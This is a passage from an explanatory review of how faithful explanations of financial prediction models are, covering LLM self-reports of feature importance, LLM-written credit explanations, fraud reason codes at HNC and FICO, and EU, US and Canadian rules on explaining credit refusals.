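Even a clean intervention leaves much unexplained. Strengthening a feature far beyond its normal level shows that it can change the output, but not whether it usually does, which is what someone explaining an ordinary rating needs to know. Switching the feature off would test this more directly. The autoencoder also rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so part of the calculation may lie outside its 16,384 features. Tatsat and Shater note that finding an important part of a model does not always show how an input such as a credit score influenced the decision. They also warn that strong steering can have unintended effects, and that nobody can analyse much larger models by hand.

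### Asking the model which inputs matter

Most users of a commercial language model cannot see its activations, but they can ask it which inputs matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation of its income prediction, which named occupation but left out race and marital status, was a single case. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, made a broader comparison in December 2025, using four small open models and three tables of financial data:

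- 7,027 Polish companies, 271 of which went bankrupt within a year
- 79,206 LendingClub loans, 80.3% of which the borrowers repaid
- 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong, 478 of whom did not have their licences renewed within the next month

The researchers gave each model a company's, borrower's or worker's details and asked for a probability, without showing it any solved examples. They then named one input at a time and asked the model whether that input's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. For comparison, they computed SHAP values for 250 cases from each table. They counted an input's effect as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the input (a correlation above 0.1), negative if the correlation was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise.

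They asked for each direction both with and without a short reason. The percentages below are averages over the three tables, and the counts add up the 47 numerical inputs:

| Model | Agreement, direction only | Agreement, with a reason | Inputs matched, direction only | Inputs matched, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 23 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21 of 47 | 21 of 47 |
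| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 11 of 47 | 14 of 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 14 of 47 | 16 of 47 |

Random guessing would score 33%, which is a weak baseline because always giving the most common of the three directions would score at least as much. When the models were asked for a reason, the score fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and table, although AlMarri and colleagues describe the benefit of asking as consistent. Llama matched 21 inputs either way, and its average rose only because the loan table has fewer inputs, so each one counts for more.

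These results are poor, but they may not measure what the models can report about themselves. The question was about the task rather than the model's own predictions, so a correct answer about lending could count as an error. The wording was also ambiguous. The positive class in the bankruptcy table was bankruptcy, so a model that answered "positive" for a profit ratio may have meant that profit is good for a company. AlMarri and colleagues plot two cases from this table, one from Qwen and one from Mistral, in which the model answered "positive" but the SHAP values fell as the input rose. This misunderstanding would produce the same pattern for any measure of financial health.

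AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" shaped the answers, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. But without examples or names, a model would have nothing to base an answer on.

Some of the models also predicted poorly. On the licence data, Llama gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one 44% of the time, and Qwen did so 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can have sensible general knowledge about why people leave their jobs and still make bad predictions from a row of numbers. Its stated effects would then disagree with its SHAP values because its predictions were wrong.

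SHAP is a useful standard here because it measures what the model does, but it is far from perfect. Each case took about 440 runs of the language model, and the whole study took about 1.3 million. To limit the number of runs, the researchers used only five typical cases as baselines and four random orders of the inputs. They acknowledge that other choices could change the SHAP values.

Reducing each input to a single direction loses even more information. The example network responds the same way to returns above and below the average. If the days were spread evenly on both sides of the average, the study's method would therefore count "neutral" as the correct answer for the return, even though the return can cancel a forecast.

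The direction of an input's effect can also change within the input's range. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025), a companion study of loans, found that Gemma's answer did not reflect such a change. Its answer was that a higher ratio of debt to income reduces the chance of repayment, but its SHAP values turned positive at high ratios. A simpler check would be to ask the model how its estimate for a particular borrower would change if that ratio rose from 20 to 30, then make the change and run the model again. This check would need no SHAP values, and the question would be about the model's own behaviour.

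The October study also shows that a weaker predictor can have a more sensible explanation. LightGBM, a tree-based model trained on the loans, predicted repayment better than any of the three language models tested. But according to the SHAP values, a high interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment and lowered the language models'. Most lenders would prefer the language models' explanation. LightGBM's result may have arisen because its inputs also included the loan's sub-grade, a detailed risk rating closely tied to the interest rate, which already accounted for most of the risk.

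### Asking about another model's decisions

A lender could also ask a language model to explain a decision by a conventional credit model. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested this on LendingClub data with 24 inputs. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, then asked three commercial language models for the four most important inputs in each of 500 decisions. The language models saw the borrower's details, the predicted probability and the outcome of the loan, but not the attributions. The table gives the average share of the true top four that they named, with and without two worked examples:

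| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would score 17% on average, so without examples, the language models were often worse than chance. This is unsurprising because the prompt contains a borrower's details and a score but almost nothing about how the credit model produced it, so the language model has to fall back on general knowledge of lending. All three language models now have more capable successors, but better knowledge of lending would not reveal which of several correlated inputs a particular credit model uses.

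The reference ranking for the logistic regression may also be odd. Geng and colleagues define an input's contribution as its weight times its value, without subtracting the average. Unless they centred the inputs first, this compares each borrower with someone whose inputs are all zero, and an input that is large for everyone can rank near the top every time. That would help explain why general knowledge did so badly and why two examples helped so much.

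But when Geng and colleagues supplied the ranking and asked the language models just to return it as a list, they found only one mistake in 3,000 outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed delinquencies in the past "2 Years" to "2 Months". Every other list had the right inputs in the right order. The models copied the explanation reliably, but the lists contained no sentences and did not state whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

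### From attributions to sentences

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) audits a system that explains its credit predictions in written sentences. The system's credit model combines four tree-based models with a neural network, and by the paper's measurements it predicted default accurately in a public set of 32,581 loan applications. For each applicant, the system averages SHAP and LIME scores and passes the four largest to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt gives the direction of each score, the applicant's details and the predicted risk, and asks for two or three sentences. Phi-2 always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

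Pratama and Tseng check that the text names only factors from the four supplied, that every direction it states matches the attribution, and that it mentions the largest factor. They applied these checks to the text for one applicant, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% probability of default.

| Factor | Attribution | Written explanation |
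|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | Lowers risk (−0.072) | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk (−0.057) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.009) | Raises risk |

The text failed all three checks. It left out the loan amount, which was by far the most important factor. It also reversed three of the four directions it stated and named age, which was not among the four factors supplied. But it was fluent and gave the correct level of risk, so a busy loan officer would probably have accepted it.

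The three reversals are not equally serious. Age had almost no effect, and the prompt did not include its direction, so the text contradicted the prompt on at most two factors. Pratama and Tseng write in one place that the text reversed three of the four factors given in the prompt, but this cannot be right if age was not one of the four.

They suggest that Phi-2's general beliefs about credit, such as that venture loans are speculative and young borrowers are risky, overrode the evidence. This does not explain the mistake about income, because their own example of such a belief, that a high income is good, would have led to the correct direction. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described the applicant as high-risk, and Phi-2 presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for the high risk. This would be easy to test by giving Phi-2 the same four factors with a low predicted risk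 and checking whether all the directions changed.

Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case cannot give an error rate. It also cannot show whether a larger model would make the same mistakes. They propose checking several hundred explanations automatically, which would answer both questions. The three checks would have caught this explanation before anyone read it, so in the meantime a lender could run them on every text and use a fixed template whenever one fails.

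Passing the checks would show only that the text matches the attributions. In this system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but often ranked them differently, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP. Pratama and Tseng point out that averaging two such rankings does not produce a consensus. The four factors in the prompt also account for only about 72% of an applicant's total attribution, so even a perfect summary of them would leave out the rest.

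Their warning against trusting any stated direction is less convincing. They base it on income's attribution having its more common sign only 53% of the time across 100 applicants, which they describe as close to a coin flip, but a good explanation should vary like this. Even in the simple linear loan score, the sign of income's attribution splits roughly in half, because it depends on whether the applicant earns more or less than the average. To test whether the directions are unreliable, they would have to explain the same applicant repeatedly or compare applicants with similar incomes and debts.

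### Explaining forecasts from the news

*Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) tests both the evidence behind a forecast and the text written about it. Its system collects articles about a company, uses the language model RoBERTa to score each one as bullish, bearish or neutral, and takes a weighted average of the scores to predict whether the stock will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next 1 to 31 days. The paper tests the system on 192 cases from eight US companies.

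One test of how much a forecast depended on particular articles was to remove the articles that supported it, starting with the most influential, until the forecast changed. The median number of removals was ten, but one was enough in 20 cases. This is a sound test of which articles mattered because it reruns the step that combines them. It does not show why RoBERTa scored an article as bullish. The system uses LIME to explain those scores by highlighting words, but the removal test does not check the highlights.

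A Llama model then wrote a summary from the influential articles and other results. Karaoglu and Gowda generated five summaries for each of 30 cases, and an automatic check found no statements in the 150 summaries that were unsupported by the material Llama received. Summaries of the same case were also very similar, with an average score of 0.963, where 1 means identical. These results are encouraging after the Phi-2 example, but they do not show whether the material itself was reliable.

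The forecasts themselves were poor. RoBERTa was right 37.5% of the time, and none of the four other models tested reached the 48.4% accuracy of always predicting little change. The published scores imply that RoBERTa predicted a fall 70 times and was right only nine times. An investor who read a clear, well-sourced summary of one of those 70 forecasts would have been well informed about the news but given a price prediction that was probably wrong.

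Karaoglu and Gowda also rated the evidence behind each forecast, lowering the rating if, for example, removing a few articles changed the forecast or most articles came from one source. Forecasts with a high rating were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a medium rating and 26.3% for a low one. The ratings could help an investor decide which forecasts to ignore, but even the highly rated forecasts were only one percentage point more accurate than always predicting little change.

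## What happens when lenders, investors and regulators rely on these explanations?

People have acted on explanations of financial networks since at least the early 1990s, when card issuers began using networks to look for fraud. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, by Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, describes one such system. HNC, the company where Levey developed his loan-scoring method, filed it as a patent application in 1992. The network computes a fraud score from the details of a payment, the card's last seven days of transactions and a profile of the previous six months. If the score exceeds a cutoff, the system flags the account or, in its fastest version, blocks the payment.

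An analyst then sees the score on a screen, along with explanations drawn from reason codes, which are short standard statements of why a score is high. The application allows any technique for choosing the codes, but Levey's is the preferred one. A wrong code does limited damage here, because the same screen lists the card's recent transactions. If the stated reason is unusually large purchases, the analyst can check the amounts immediately.

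Other errors are harder to notice. When an input is missing, the program fills in its average from the training data. If Levey's method uses the same average as its default value, it replaces the average with itself, so the missing input always scores zero. The analyst can't tell from this score that the missing information might have changed the prediction.

HNC also proposed a second network, trained only on payments that scored highly on the first. Each payment's reason codes come from whichever network produced its final score, and the two networks often rely on different inputs. Two nearly identical payments on either side of the cutoff score could therefore get different reasons, even if each explanation is faithful to the network that scored the payment.

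### Looking up a reason

HNC soon wanted a faster method. In *Fast explanations of scored observations*, a later HNC patent, Titan objects to methods that replace each input with its average and run the network again. A network with 100 inputs would need 100 extra runs for every payment, and card issuers had to score thousands or tens of thousands of payments an hour. Levey's shortcut reduces the computation in each run, but it saves less in a network with several hidden layers.

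Titan's solution carries out most of its steps in advance. The program scores a large set of past payments, preferably more than 1,000. For each input, it sorts the payments by that input's value, divides them into up to 20 bins of roughly equal size and records the average score in each bin. The system's designer writes a reason for each bin. In the patent's example, one input measures how risky a type of store is. Its top bin covers values above 5.12, and the reason for that bin is that the purchase took place in a high-risk type of store.

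When a new payment arrives, the network runs once. The program then finds the bin that each input falls into and calculates:

Difference for input i = |payment's score − average score in input i's bin|

The input with the smallest difference becomes the main reason. The patent shows a payment that scored 699. With that score and some invented bin averages, the lookup might go like this:

| Input | Bin | Average score in bin | Difference from 699 |
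|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Largest 5% of payments | 640 | 59 |
| Location | Farthest from home | 520 | 179 |
| Type of store | Risk above 5.12 | 410 | 289 |
| Time of day | Late evening | 260 | 439 |

The analyst would read that the amount was too high. Finding this reason took four lookups and four subtractions, with no extra runs of the network.

The faster method loses the direct link to the network, because a bin's average shows how scores varied with one input among past payments, not what the network did with this payment. Suppose the data also include the number of purchases that day, and the network gives that input a weight of zero. Thieves often make many purchases in a day, and large ones, so past payments in the top bin might average 690. The difference would be only 9, so the number of purchases would become the main reason. Yet changing it could not affect the score, and Levey's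 method would correctly give it zero.

The rule also ranks inputs by how close their bin's average is to the payment's score, regardless of how high that average is. If the payment's location belonged to a bin with an average score of 950, the difference would be 251, so location would still rank below the amount. The method also evaluates each input separately. If the network gave a high score because of an unusual combination of ordinary values, every bin average would be low, and the closest would explain very little. Titan allows for a limit on the difference, which would prevent the method from giving a poor reason for such a payment by leaving it without one.

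The lookup can still work on a nonlinear network. On the day when a = 2 and b = 1, the example network outputs 0.005. If volume is above average as often as below it at every level of return, past outputs at a return near 2 average 0. If returns also follow a bell curve at every level of volume, past outputs at a volume near 1 average about 0.7. The lookup therefore correctly identifies the return, which sensitivities miss.

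Titan also suggests comparing each bin's average score with the outcomes in that bin. This is a useful check of the network against the data, but it does not test whether the reasons are faithful to the network.

### FICO's comparison with LIME

HNC later merged with FICO, the credit-scoring company. According to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, HNC's fraud system went on sale in 1992 as Falcon, and the lookup method became Falcon's Reason Reporter, with a patent filing in 1996. FICO reports that it was still using the method more than two decades later to help analysts investigate suspicious payments.

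FICO compared Reason Reporter with LIME on a sample of payments with high fraud scores. The two methods gave the same top three reasons for 11% of the payments and shared two of the three for 53%. They shared at most one reason for more than a third of the sample.

FICO's experts preferred Reason Reporter's explanations to LIME's where the two differed. For one payment, Reason Reporter highlighted a large amount of spending and a rapid series of authorisations, while LIME highlighted the rate of cash withdrawals, for which the experts saw no evidence. For another, LIME highlighted the rate of PIN declines, although there had been none. FICO concluded that LIME picks up local noise, which the historical averages used by Reason Reporter smooth out.

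That may be right, but the experts were judging plausibility. A network can respond to the absence of PIN declines, for example because a thief who knows the PIN never enters a wrong one. LIME's reason would then be odd but faithful to the network. FICO could have tested this by changing the decline rate and running the network again. FICO also has a commercial interest in the result, and its account does not give the sample size.

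### Who is harmed by a wrong reason?

A fraud analyst can recover from a wrong explanation of a model's prediction within minutes, but a borrower, a bank's model validator or an investor may act on one for months.

An Austrian case documents part of the harm to borrowers. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that the information the company later gave CK, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. The company also stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts, and nobody could work out from it what to correct or dispute.

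The judgment does not describe anyone correcting the wrong thing, so that part of the harm has to be reasoned out. Take the earlier loan score, income minus twice debt, with approval above 0. An applicant with an income of −1.2 and a debt of 0.5 scores −2.2. Suppose that applicants who only just pass tend to have slightly low incomes and low debts:

| | Points from income | Points from debt | Total |
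|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Average of all applicants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of those who just passed | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The main reason for the rejection is low income if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but high debt if the comparison is with those who just passed. An applicant who reads "income" may spend a year looking for better pay, and would need a rise of more than 2.2 standard deviations to pass. Cutting debt by a little over 1.1 standard deviations would also have been enough. Both reasons are faithful to the formula, but the applicant can't tell from either one how much has to change. An unfaithful reason is worse, because it can name an input that the network ignores, and changing that input won't help.

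The harm to a bank when a validator passes a faulty model is also inferred. Suppose a coding error stops a payment's location from reaching a fraud network. Titan's table would still show high average scores for payments far from home, because those payments also tend to be large. The reason codes would still list location, and a validator who read them would conclude that the network uses it. Rerunning one payment with a different location would expose the error, because the score would not change.

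There is evidence that some lenders did not properly check the reasons they gave for refusing credit. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers examinations of credit card lenders that use complex scoring models. According to Financial Services Perspectives' summary, *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025), examiners decided that certain lenders had not done enough to ensure that their refusal notices complied with the rules, and directed them to test their methods for identifying the principal reasons. These findings do not show that any particular borrower received a wrong reason.

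Even a faithful explanation can mislead an investor. If a trading network stops working because the market has changed, its weights stay the same, and an attribution may continue to list familiar factors such as value and quality. The investor may then attribute the losses to bad luck, and returns alone would take a long time to show otherwise. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 lost all its skill, its average return would typically take about 21 months, or 1.78 years, to fall two standard errors below the old average (1.5 × √1.78 ≈ 2). During that time, a convincing explanation could easily determine whether the investor stays. This is also a hypothetical example, not a documented case.

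### Do explanations make people too trusting?

In a fraud-review experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several kinds of Shapley explanation made reviewers more confident, but none reliably improved their decisions. This suggests that explanations can lead people to accept wrong predictions, although confidence is not quite the same as acceptance. A more direct test would compare how often reviewers follow the model when it is wrong, with and without an explanation.

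For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees mostly treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet, and ease of understanding as what decides whether anyone uses it. The sample was mostly European, and the researchers used the rankings to start conversations, not to calculate statistics.

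Several participants found that business staff could not understand SHAP. One had to translate SHAP charts by hand into simple descriptions such as "linear" or "inverse" for a team used to regression coefficients. Another used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words. A third stressed that people have to keep checking such text manually. These checks matter because a language model can misstate the results, as Phi-2 did when it reversed the directions of several factors in a loan explanation.

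Each translation makes an explanation easier to accept but adds a step where it can go wrong. Evite and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sabharwal and others in which SHAP increased finance managers' trust. That increase is beneficial only if the managers came to trust the right predictions.

One participant said explainability is "for the regulator mostly". If so, a bank has a reason to produce whatever explanation satisfies its regulator, so it matters whether the rules require that explanation to be true.

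### What European law requires

CK's case reached the Court of Justice because the Vienna court had to enforce an earlier order and did not know what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. An expert advised the court to require the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

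The list of scores would have tested whether the disclosed formula was faithful. If it could not reproduce other people's scores, it could not be the formula the company had used.

In February 2025, the Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system does not remove the duty to explain it.

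The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that describes a different calculation, however appealing it is. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the profile that led to the refusal and the result it had given CK.

However, the ruling does not specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful, and applicants may not be able to test it themselves. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A court could then use a list like the expert's to check the company's account.

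The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment suggests that one way to do this is to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The lender could tell the applicant in the table that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been just over 1.1 standard deviations lower. Such a statement is much easier to test than a ranking of reasons, because the lender can check it by running the model again.

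The ruling does not specify which change to report, and a large enough rise in income would also have changed the result. A statement about one change describes the model's behaviour only at that point. A participant in Evite and colleagues' study warned that finding suitable changes requires "a very expensive search" when the model is big.

According to the blog SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Hollow Explanation*, the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear explanation and a human review even if automated processing is only part of a credit assessment. The older right in CK's case covers only decisions based solely on such processing. The blog also describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that people cannot use popular explanation methods to tell whether the decision about them was wrong. That objection applies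 to faithful explanations too, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong decision.

### What US law requires

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the US rule for refusal notices, requires the principal reasons for a refusal to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must name every one that was a principal reason. A lookup that named an input with a weight of zero would break this rule.

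The commentary prioritizes faithfulness over plausibility. A lender must disclose the actual reason for its decision, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

But the notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a long credit history counted against one refused applicant. If that were a principal reason, a notice could accurately list "length of credit history", and the applicant would almost certainly think that the history was too short.

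The commentary accepts two methods for selecting reasons. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing minimum. The loan table shows both comparisons. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, one naming income and the other debt, and both would comply.

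Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a weighted sum but not of a network. The commentary also allows any method with "substantially similar" results, but doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a network. Shapley values measured against the same group of applicants are a natural extension because they reproduce the accepted methods exactly for a weighted sum. On a network, however, different versions of Shapley values can give different reasons. The law firm Skadden noted in *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) that the commentary on selecting reasons had not changed materially in more than 20 years.

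The CFPB has since withdrawn some of its advice on AI. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices, one from 2022 about complex algorithms and one from 2023 about sample forms, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. When the CFPB announced the 2023 circular, its director said there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence".

Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the rule they interpreted. The agency amended Regulation B, which contains the rule, in April 2026. CU Times' *CFPB Rescinds Guidance on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) describes changes that affect lending programmes for particular groups. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked on 24 August 2026, still includes a warning to lenders not to tick the closest reason on a standard form if they did not use that factor. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references must write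 "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

US law therefore requires the named factors to be true, but the EU ruling goes further in requiring an explanation that applicants can use.

### What Canada expects of its banks

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, covers how institutions manage their models rather than the notices they send to customers. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. OSFI expects an institution to rate the risk of each model and to review and monitor the riskier ones more closely. Model reviewers should examine whether a model is conceptually sound, including its inputs, method and assumptions.

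Under the guideline, the owner of a model that uses AI should consider how much explainability the intended use requires. The owner should also consider whether the model needs other controls, especially if it is a black box. The explainability required therefore depends on the use, and there is no fixed standard for how faithful or easy to understand an explanation must be. A bank could reasonably demand a tested explanation for a lending model and accept much less for a model that sorts customer emails.

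According to the letter published with OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some throughout the final version. OSFI's *Backgrounder* notes that the guideline does not prohibit any particular type of model.

### Would simpler models be better?

A lender could avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree. Nobody then needs a second model or a separate program to explain it. Evite and colleagues note that such models remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit, though they may predict less well from complex data.

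Two of the participants went further and said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. They were describing supervision as they understood it rather than quoting a rule. Another participant, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial AI system without explainability would not get approval.

Using an interpretable model instead of a network may reduce accuracy only slightly. Evite and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas in which some interpretable models achieved excellent returns for their risk at a low "cost of explainability". The short formula for Nasdaq trades also predicted returns better than a far larger network for most of the stocks tested. In cases like these, there is little reason to accept the risks of relying on explanations of a network.

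In other cases, a complex model may well be worth having. One participant described a credit model in Asia that used unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to an app. The bank expanded its credit card base by 40% and brought in about $5 million in transactions. But the account includes no comparison with a simpler model trained on the same data, so the gain may have come from the data rather than the model's complexity.

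*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. Of these leaders, 63% were willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The choice was hypothetical, with no indication of how much better the model would have to be, and SAS and Microsoft both sell AI products. The leaders' willingness is more worrying because only 18% of the banks had fully working processes for governing AI.

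Simple models can also produce conflicting explanations. The loan score has only two inputs and two weights, yet the main reason for its result changed with the comparison group. Anyone can see that the comparison caused the disagreement in a model this simple, but in a network it could also come from the explanation method or a fault in the model.

Some supervisors now put less weight on having a person review each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. The fraud-review experiment gives this view some support.

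Canada's guideline mentions controls that work even when nobody understands a model, such as limiting its uses, monitoring it more closely or holding capital against possible losses. An investor could likewise decide in advance how large a loss will end a strategy, whatever the attributions show. Lenders can use such controls too, but they must still give refused applicants the reasons that the law requires.
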